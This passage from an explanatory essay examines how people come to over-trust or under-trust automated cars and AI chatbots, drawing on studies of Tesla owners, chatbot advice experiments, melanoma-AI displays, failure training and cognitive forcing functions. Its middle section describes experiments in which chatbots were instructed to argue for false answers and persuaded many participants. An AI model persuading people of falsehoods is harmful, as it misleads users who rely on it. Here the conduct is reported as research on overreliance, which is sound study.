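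An owner impressed by a rescue clip could overestimate the chance of a rare save and, after months of uneventful driving, underestimate the chance of a rare failure. Both errors would encourage the owner to rely on the car. This is an inference from separate lines of research, since the students in Haifa were choosing between gambles and had not watched any clips.

### An adviser that is always wrong

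Unlike Thomann, who found out that his car had missed the van, people who take advice from a chatbot often never learn whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much such feedback affects trust.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so a typical participant got about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was usually a chatbot (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the fourth experiment), and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth,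 it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback).

The last three columns show how many people ended up with the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on the adviser's record in the first four.

| Experiment | Participant's own answer | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
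| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, chatbot | Sure, correct or not | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Sure, correct or not | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people got feedback, they relied much more on a chatbot that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. In those groups, 48 percent followed the chatbot that was always wrong and 38 percent followed the one that was always right, a gap that could easily be chance. Each group had about 50 people, so the margin of error on the gap was roughly 20 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest advantage for the accurate chatbot, though the second experiment found no advantage either.

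People without feedback did notice some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, when a chatbot disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. They also said afterwards that the better chatbot had made fewer mistakes. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both equally, so resisting particular false answers had not made them warier of the chatbot that gave them.

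Feedback did not fully close this gap between trust and reliance. In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Although they had seen it get its first four answers wrong, 61 percent still adopted its fifth answer.

Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on chatbots starts high and falls only when people get evidence of errors. In their fourth experiment, 83 percent of people adopted the chatbot's answer the first time it disagreed with them, while 50 percent did so with a human adviser. People who already follow a chatbot that readily have little room to become more reliant on it.

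The third experiment suggests that confirmed successes can also raise reliance, at least among people who are sure of their own answer. When the chatbot had always been right, 67 percent of those who had seen proof of this followed it, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

In that experiment, feedback made people worse off. The chatbot's fifth answer was always false, and its good record led two-thirds of the group to abandon a correct answer. Their trust was reasonable, though. Participants got 45 percent of the questions wrong even when they were at least 90 percent confident, so an adviser with four right answers out of four seemed more reliable than their own judgment. Thomann was in much the same position, because his car really did have a good record and he was relying on it when the car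 failed.

The experiments differed greatly from everyday use. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for a correct answer. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the first two had only 35 to 50 people in each group. The chatbot was also trying to persuade people of falsehoods, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are accidental and may be easier or harder to spot. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people follow bad advice from ChatGPT. The effect of feedback is better supported, because Jones and colleagues found it when comparing the first two experiments and again in the third, where they assigned feedback at random.

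### When people can see the errors

In studies of automated driving, where people see the car fail, their stated trust closely follows its performance. *An Investigation of Drivers’ Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing whether a first impression lasts. In the study, 42 students watched simulated clips of an automated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck. The car succeeded in all of the first ten clips for half the students and failed in all ten for the rest. Everyone then watched 20 more clips, in which the car failed once, four times or six times.

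The students who had started with ten successes lowered their trust ratings to match the car's performance within about two clips, and those who had started with ten failures raised theirs within about four. Over the 20 clips, trust depended on how often the car failed, and whether the first ten were successes or failures made no significant difference.

However, the questionnaire asked how much students trusted the car "in this situation". Ratings fell sharply after a failure and rose again after the next success, so students may have been judging the clip they had just seen rather than revising their view of the car.

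The students' choices gave a different result. Each clip paused before the car reacted, and students said whether they would take over. The first ten clips had a lasting effect, while the car's accuracy had no significant effect. Ayoub and colleagues take this as a sign that early successes had made students more reliant. But their score counted how often a student's choice matched what the car was about to do, so a high score could also mean that the student was good at predicting failures. The failures all happened in bad weather, which was a useful clue. The result gives reason to suspect, but does not establish, that first impressions last longer in behaviour than in what people say.

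In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) varied first impressions with videos. Of their 70 participants, some watched a video about the dangers of self-driving cars, some watched one about the safety benefits, and the rest watched neither. The videos changed people's trust considerably. Everyone then watched recordings of two real journeys. One went smoothly, but in the other the car could not get through a construction zone and its remote support team gave it the wrong guidance. In all three groups, trust averaged between 5.1 and 5.4 out of 7 after the smooth journey and between 3.2 and 3.5 after the bad one, and the introductory video no longer made a significant difference.

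In the experiment with the renamed Cadillac, however, false beliefs survived half an hour of uneventful driving. Experience can correct a false impression only if it includes the kind of event the impression is wrong about.

Even a visible failure may lower trust only briefly. In two simulator experiments in Germany, drivers repeatedly rated their trust during an automated journey, and their trust rose gradually as long as nothing went wrong. In the first experiment, a malfunction lowered average trust from 5.7 to 5.1 out of 7, but it returned to 5.7 after one more successful manoeuvre. By the end, these drivers trusted the car as much as those who had seen no malfunction.

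That quick recovery may have been justified, even though the car had malfunctioned in one of seven overtaking manoeuvres. The car had warned the driver, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, so drivers could reasonably have concluded that it fails safely. Thomann could not have concluded that about his car.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found a much harsher reaction. Participants chose whether to stake their earnings on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. This is underreliance, since it led people to prefer the worse forecaster.

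Logg (2019) points out that others have cited this work as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about what people do after seeing an algorithm err. Jones and colleagues' participants followed chatbots readily enough before they had seen any mistakes. Their fourth experiment fits the idea that people punish machines more than humans for errors. A chatbot that had been right half the time persuaded 55 percent of people, compared with 90 percent for one with a perfect record. For human advisers, the figures were 45 and 51 percent. But the human advisers often explained even correct answers badly, which could be why a perfect record helped them so little.

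People's reactions seem to depend on whether they can see a system's errors and what else they could use. They keep relying on a system if they get no proof of its errors. If an error is obvious but harmless and the system then works well, they soon forgive it. They are most likely to abandon a system if its errors are obvious and a person could do the job instead. Forecasting meets both conditions, because people can forecast too, and even a very good forecast is usually off by a little, so anyone who watches an algorithm forecast will see it err. A good car, by contrast, may go for months without an obvious error. This explanation is tentative because the experiments differed in many other ways.

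### Drivers on their own habits

For *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 Tesla users in the first half of 2022. They had used Autopilot for more than two years on average, so they had had plenty of time to correct a first impression. Ninety-three percent said they trusted Autopilot, and none said they distrusted it.

They were much warier of FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving, which 42 percent trusted and 36 percent distrusted. Most of them used both systems, so they did not simply trust anything made by Tesla. Several complained that FSD Beta was hesitant or unpredictable, which suggests that frequent, obvious faults keep trust down. Trust may also have been lower because Tesla had warned users by email that FSD Beta might do the wrong thing at the worst time, and because they had used it for only eight months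 on average.

Uneventful use of Autopilot had the effect that Thomann described. One driver said its consistency had built up trust, "rightly or wrongly". Another said that after seeing it work often enough, they let their guard down and no longer held the wheel with both hands. A third had stopped keeping a foot close to the brake.

Some drivers also described near-miss saves. One said that a car in the next lane had veered towards theirs from the blind spot. "I didn't see it, but Autopilot saw it, and reacted," they said, and they were very impressed. The story closely resembles Brown's, and Nordhoff and Hagenzieker list such safety benefits among the sources of trust. They also counted how often groups of related words occurred close together in the interviews. Words about safety benefits, such as "saved" and "avoided", appeared 232 times near words for feeling safe and 232 times near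 words for feeling unsafe. The safety-benefit words also included "truck" and "trailer", so many of the matches may have had nothing to do with rescues. The interviews show that owners remember saves and connect them with trust, but they don't show that a save made anyone watch the road less.

Most of these drivers understood what kind of system they had. In the interviews, 79 percent said Autopilot does not make the car autonomous, and 90 percent knew they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Some still looked away from the road, including one who felt safe doing so "for a couple minutes". Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that understanding a system correctly does not guarantee using it properly. Investigators could not tell whether Brown was unaware of Tesla's guidance or ignored it, but these interviews show that some experienced owners knowingly ignore it.

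Researchers first described automation-induced complacency in aviation, where crews monitored highly reliable automation less closely. This complacency can make a more reliable system more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose one car fails once in 1,000 stops and its wary driver catches 99 percent of the failures, which leaves one crash in 100,000 stops. A better car fails once in 5,000 stops, but its relaxed driver catches only 80 percent of the failures. That leaves one crash in 25,000 stops, four times the crash rate of the first car. A driver who relaxed only slightly would still be safer in the better car.

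It is hard to say how common such inattention is. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker recruited participants through social media groups and personal referrals. Of the interviewees, 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers, so the group may have been unusually enthusiastic or well informed. NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes and the case of the driver who said he was asleep when his Tesla hit a police car show that inattention still happens, but not how often.

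Repeated use also teaches drivers how closely the car monitors them. One participant admitted to writing an entire email while driving a Model X, knowing that its cabin camera was not monitoring them. The same person said they could not do that in a Model 3, where the camera did monitor the driver.

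## Showing users how a system fails

Chris Thomann's earlier driving had not taught him that his Tesla could miss a stationary van, and he found out when it hit one. To learn about rare failures more safely, users need someone to show them. One proposal is that people who publicise AI systems should communicate failures as memorably as successes. A company that shared a dashcam video of a rescue would also share an equally dramatic and prominent video of a crash, instead of describing the car's limits only in the manual.

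The proposal assumes that rescues mislead people because they are memorable, and that failures are easier to forget. Both assumptions are doubtful, because vividness had a small and inconsistent effect in experiments, and crashes often get more publicity than rescues. Even if both are true, making failures equally memorable can introduce a new error.

### One rescue clip and one crash clip

Suppose a car would crash on one trip in 1,000 if nobody stepped in. A new owner watches two equally vivid clips of it, one of a rescue and one of a crash. If she judges the car by the examples that come to mind, one success and one failure, she may conclude that it fails about half the time, which is 500 times the true rate.

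Few people would take the clips so literally, but when the true rate is this low, shifting an estimate even slightly towards one half raises it a lot. If she gave the clips a weight of 2 percent and the true rate 98 percent, she would expect a crash on one trip in 91.

Suppose a car meets danger on one trip in 100 and handles nine dangers out of ten. It then crashes on one trip in 1,000 and makes nine rescues for every crash. Showing a user one clip of a rescue and one of a crash would overstate how often the car crashes, both in dangerous moments and across all trips. Showing trips in the right proportion would take 999 clips of successful trips for each crash. At 41 seconds each, the length of Joshua Brown's video, they would run for more than 11 hours, and most would show uneventful trips rather than rescues.

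Overestimating how often the car fails might still make an owner safer. At two trips a day, an owner who never watched the road would have a 52 percent chance of crashing within a year. An owner who has seen only the rescue might take that risk, but one who thinks the car fails on every other trip will watch closely or drive it herself. But a similar overestimate of how often emergency braking fails could lead her to switch off a feature that protects her.

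Showing one clip of a success and one of a failure is much fairer when the failures are systematic. In the track tests after Brown's death, the cars avoided most rear-end collisions but could not handle crossing traffic. A clip of each test would show what usually happens in that situation. Viewers would only have to notice that the outcome depended on the other vehicle's direction, which a caption could point out.

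### What a warning is supposed to change

People who want to publicise failures may want to lower trust overall, tell users the correct failure rate, or teach them which conditions cause failures. These aims can conflict. A frightening story might make Ada, who accepted every answer in the worked example, act like Ben, who rejected some at random. Telling her that the system is right 80 percent of the time would correct her belief without showing her which answers to reject. To become more like Cleo, she would have to learn what kinds of question the system gets wrong.

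### Stories and rates in medicine

Medical researchers have tested something close to the two clips, using written stories about treatments. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write patient decision aids, describes experiments by Ubel on treatments for angina, a kind of chest pain. Prospective jurors in Philadelphia read that angioplasty helps 50 percent of patients and bypass surgery helps 75 percent. Most also read stories from individual patients. The angioplasty stories were always split evenly between successes and failures. For surgery, some people read three successes and one failure, matching the 75 percent success rate, while others read equal numbers of each.

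| Stories about surgery | Chose surgery, first experiment | Chose surgery, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes, one failure | 44% | 37% |
| Equal numbers | 30% | 34% |
| No stories about either treatment | – | 58% |

The first experiment supports the worry about the two clips, since showing equal numbers of successes and failures made surgery less popular even though everyone had the true rates. Showing stories in proportion to those rates instead made no significant difference in the second experiment, where both sets of stories left surgery far less popular than no stories did. Surgery is not necessarily the right choice, and the stories may have made people think harder about having an operation, but they gave no new information about how often it works.

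Reading about a single failure can also affect people's judgment. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, told people about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections were 87.3 percent effective against chronic headaches among 1,000 patients. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued. If 87.3 percent means that the injections helped 873 people, Jamie was one of the 127 they did not help, so the statistic already included her. Yet reading about her made people think the treatment was less effective and less willing to try it or give it to their child. Line and colleagues found this effect in all four experiments.

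It can help to show the rate as a pictograph, or icon array, which is a grid of small figures with, for example, 75 out of 100 coloured in. In an experiment by Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), among people who had read patients' stories, 40 percent of those who saw a pictograph chose bypass surgery, compared with 27 percent of those who did not. In *The Role of Information Visualisation and Anecdotal Evidence*, however, medical students judged a pill for preventing heart disease, and an icon array only partly countered the stories. It seemed to reduce their effect on how well the students thought the pill worked, but the stories still affected the students' willingness to prescribe it.

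How reliable a car looks in a pictograph also depends heavily on what the figures stand for. For the car in the thought experiment, a grid of 1,000 trips would have one dark figure, and the car would look almost perfect. A grid of 1,000 owners who go a year without watching the road would have 518. Both grids are accurate, but the grid of owners is more useful to someone deciding whether to stop watching.

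### Showing people an AI's limits before they use it

The medical experiments measured how stories change people's choices, but not how well people judge an AI. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person saw photographs of 15 skin lesions, each with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had most influenced it. People rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and those with the closest estimates could win a bonus.

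Beforehand, everyone read about the benefits and risks of medical AI and learned how to read the display. The researchers then gave each participant one of five introductions. The first had no example predictions, the second had two confident ones, the third had two unconfident ones, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth had one of each plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output for the same lesion.

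| Introduction | Average trust in each prediction (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Confident examples | 70 |
| Unconfident examples | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus the demonstration | 73 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. People trusted the AI about six points more when they had seen how easily it could go wrong than when they had seen no examples, and their estimates of its accuracy rose by about the same amount. They may have taken the frankness as a sign that the developers were competent, or the extra explanation may have made the display easier to follow. The demonstration itself may have added little, since trust was only two points higher than with one example of each kind alone.

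To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues compared people's judgements with six measures of the AI's performance, such as the share of predictions it got right and the share of melanomas it found. The demonstration group's calibration differed significantly from that of the no-examples group on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. No other introduction reliably affected how well trust was calibrated. A general questionnaire about trust in the AI showed no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for differences between the people in each group.

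It is hard to say whether 73 is better than 67, because average trust in all five groups was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the predictions people had seen. Ventura and colleagues call the differences between the two groups "inconsistent". The result is good evidence that showing people an AI's weaknesses need not lower their trust, but it is not evidence that doing so makes their trust more accurate.

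Calibration did not steadily improve with practice either. Participants never learned which lesions were melanomas, so they lacked the feedback that made people warier of bad chatbots in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

The researchers had divided the predictions into five sets of 15. The set a person saw explained 31 to 33 percent of the variation in calibration, while the introduction explained about 3 percent. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good their set was, but part of the effect may be an artefact of measuring calibration as the distance between trust and accuracy. Suppose the AI gets 70 percent right in one set and 90 percent in another, and everybody rates their trust at 70. People with the first set then look perfectly calibrated and people with the second are 20 points off, even though nobody noticed how good their set was. The sets explained only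 about 6 percent of the variation in trust itself, which suggests that people noticed much less than the larger figure implies.

### Training in which the system fails

People may learn more from a failure they have to deal with than from one they read about. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

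In the main test, the aid worked for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent (about eight of ten) overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent (about two of 11) of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The groups were small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups overlooked it at similar rates, 22 and 18 percent. The warned group had apparently learned as much from one surprise during the test as the others had from the training. Training is therefore most valuable where the first surprise could be fatal, as it was for Brown.

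The lesson also did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end, the aid sounded the alarm correctly but gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had trained on missed alarms did no better than the other group. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, also with 24 participants, people who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not check more often while the alarm was silent. Similarly, a driver who has practised with a car that fails to brake may be no quicker to notice one that swerves for no reason. Trainers would therefore have to include each important kind of failure, and they can only include the ones they know about.

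Even knowing what to look for did not always help. One in five students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong.

Failure training also has to show failures more often than they happen in real use, because no trainee has time for 1,000 trips to see one crash. The aid, for example, missed a fifth of the faults in training. Trainees could learn how a system fails but greatly overestimate how often, unless somebody also tells them the true rate.

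Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, instead tried to teach drivers when it was safe to use automation. Their imaginary car could drive itself at 50 to 70 mph on motorways and similar roads, but not in heavy rain, around sharp bends or where the lane markings had faded. All 96 drivers read an owner's manual, and half also worked through 20 video clips of real roads. For each clip, they decided whether it was safe to switch on the automation, then read the correct answer and the reason.

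Before and after training, everyone took a similar test with 20 other clips, without being shown the answers. The video-training group's score rose from 9.8 to 17.8, and the manual-only group's rose from 11.1 to 13.9. However, 17 of the 20 clips in each test showed unsafe conditions, so somebody who answered "no" every time would have scored 17. The video training had the same mix, so the drivers may partly have learned to answer "no".

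The drivers' explanations are better evidence that they learned about particular conditions. Before training, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group thought the automation would be safe on a road with poor lane markings, often because traffic was light or visibility was good. Afterwards, 39 of the video group and 24 of the manual group gave the markings as a reason not to use the automation. Trust fell in both groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown what the videos added. A test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe roads would show how much of the improvement was general caution.

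Written information did worse in a driving simulator. In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues had 28 people watch videos of a partially automated car in city traffic and press a button whenever they thought it could no longer handle the situation. Half had first received a description of what the car could and could not do, but this did not appear to improve their decisions. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, participants had to recall a written limit and recognise the situation while the car was moving, as a real driver must. Merriman and colleagues, by contrast, tested people straight after training on clips much like the ones they had practised with, and did not observe anyone driving.

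Driving on varied roads with an expert may be a good compromise. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018), 106 employees of a Dutch ministry drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, in town and on a rural road while an expert sat beside them and explained the car's functions. The drivers' trust rose for following traffic on a motorway (from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5) and for braking behind a car that brakes hard, both of which the cars could manage. It fell for five other situations, including motorway curves (from 3.6 to 2.8), where the cars sometimes strayed out of their lane.

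This is a better result than the half-hour drive with Super Cruise, after which many people wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve. The Dutch drivers had been through curves that their cars handled badly. They also lost trust in the car's ability to brake for a deer, though none of them had seen it try. The expert may have explained that limit, or the drivers may have become warier in general. Their trust in night driving fell too, although nobody had driven at night, which suggests some general wariness. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the driving or the expert made the difference.

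Schools could teach people how AI fails before they use any particular system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) proposes making calibrated trust a goal of machine learning lessons in which pupils sort cards by hand, draw decision trees and then train a model. Pupils who have built a model that misclassifies an animal may understand why its errors look different from a person's. That would address human projection directly, but the paper does not test the proposal.

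### Help at the moment of decision

Training helps only if people still remember it when they need it. A system could instead help people with each decision, for example by showing how confident it is in each answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain. If 15 of the wrong answers are among those 100, a user who checks them will find three-quarters of the mistakes, while checking 100 answers at random would find two on average. But if only five of the mistakes are marked, the user will miss 15, and may trust the unmarked answers more than before. The value of the display depends on how well the marks match the mistakes and on whether people use them. Reviewing earlier experiments, Ventura and colleagues report that the accuracy people observe often influences them more than the accuracy or confidence a system states.

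Explaining the answer is a less promising aid. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations more readily. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, users can easily check a chatbot's answer about a bus time if it links to the timetable, but a long explanation of why a headache is harmless gives them no easy way to check that claim.

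A cognitive forcing function makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. An online experiment from 2021 tested several of these with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while those given a forcing function had to commit to their own answer first, ask for the suggestion or wait for it.

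| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions clearly reduced overreliance, although people still did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. The overall score barely changed, which implies that forcing functions made people do worse when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages mean that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67 percent of the time with a forcing function. The estimate is rough because the averages are rounded, but it suggests that people with a forcing function caught more errors and also rejected,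 or never looked at, some good advice.

That trade-off gets worse when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong on only 20 questions in 1,000 and forcing functions change people's behaviour by the same percentages. People would gain about four right answers and lose about 49. The forcing function would then be worth using only if following a wrong answer did roughly 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true when a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, but not when it suggests a recipe.

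Other tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, such people also gained less from forcing functions on the complete task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute. Forcing functions may mostly help people already inclined to check. They may also be unpopular, because the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it again.

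Language models produce output that is longer and more complicated to check than the name of an ingredient. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing functions on people who were writing with an AI that first drew up a plan. One group had help examining the plan's assumptions, another had help asking "what if" questions about it, a third had both and a fourth had neither. The researchers measured lost useful reliance directly by counting how often people doubted or corrected output that contained no errors. The group with no forcing function did this most and the group that examined assumptions did it least, but none of the differences was significant. The study found no evidence that questioning a plan makes people reject good work, though it does not rule out a small effect.

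Committing to an answer first may protect people even less in conversations. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues gave their own answer before they talked to the chatbot, yet in one experiment most of them switched to its answer the first time it disagreed. Committing to an answer may still have helped somewhat. The experiments can't rule this out because they had no comparison group that saw the chatbot's answer first.

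### Incident collections and published limitations

Trainers and designers need examples of real failures, and they can find some in public collections of incidents. Like rescue clips, these collections don't record how many times a system was used, so they don't show how often it fails. A chatbot with 200 recorded harmful incidents may fail less often than one with 50 if it has 40 times as many users or if journalists watch it more closely.

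A collection of AI incidents may also include successes. The OECD's monitor, for example, includes Phoebe Tesoriere's diagnosis, in which ChatGPT helped. In the federal list of Tesla crashes, the redaction of the accounts matters more for teaching than the missing mileage. The accounts could show what kind of road or manoeuvre brings on a failure, so one well-described crash would be more useful to an instructor than 100 entries with only a date and a speed.

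Developers' documents can supply part of what the collections lack. Ventura and colleagues point to model cards, a standard format for describing what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. Test results come with a denominator, since the developer knows how many questions the model answered. But this may not be the denominator a user needs, because in the trial by Bean and colleagues, language models named relevant conditions far more often on their own than people did with their help. Some products don't even offer test results. Ventura and colleagues cite a review of skin apps with AI features that found little validation and patchy information about the evidence behind them.

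It is also unclear whether many users read such documents. The nearest evidence comes from car manuals. Merriman and colleagues report that 70 percent of the drivers in their study said they had read their own car's manual, but only 28 percent had read all of it. They also cite a 2002 survey of 365 drivers, in which 41 percent had not opened their manual and the rest had read about half on average. Most chatbot users are probably less familiar with model cards than car owners are with manuals. The main readers of model cards may be journalists, researchers and people who write training material, who could pass on the important parts.

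A warning about an AI system could be both memorable and accurate if it included a story, the situation in which the system fails, and how often it fails there. A warning based on the test of ChatGPT Health could describe a patient who is struggling to breathe and is advised to wait, then add that this happened in 28 of 32 test answers about asthma. But the 32 answers came from only two written cases, the right advice for the asthma patient is disputed, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The publisher would have to repeat the test with more cases, and again each time the model changed.
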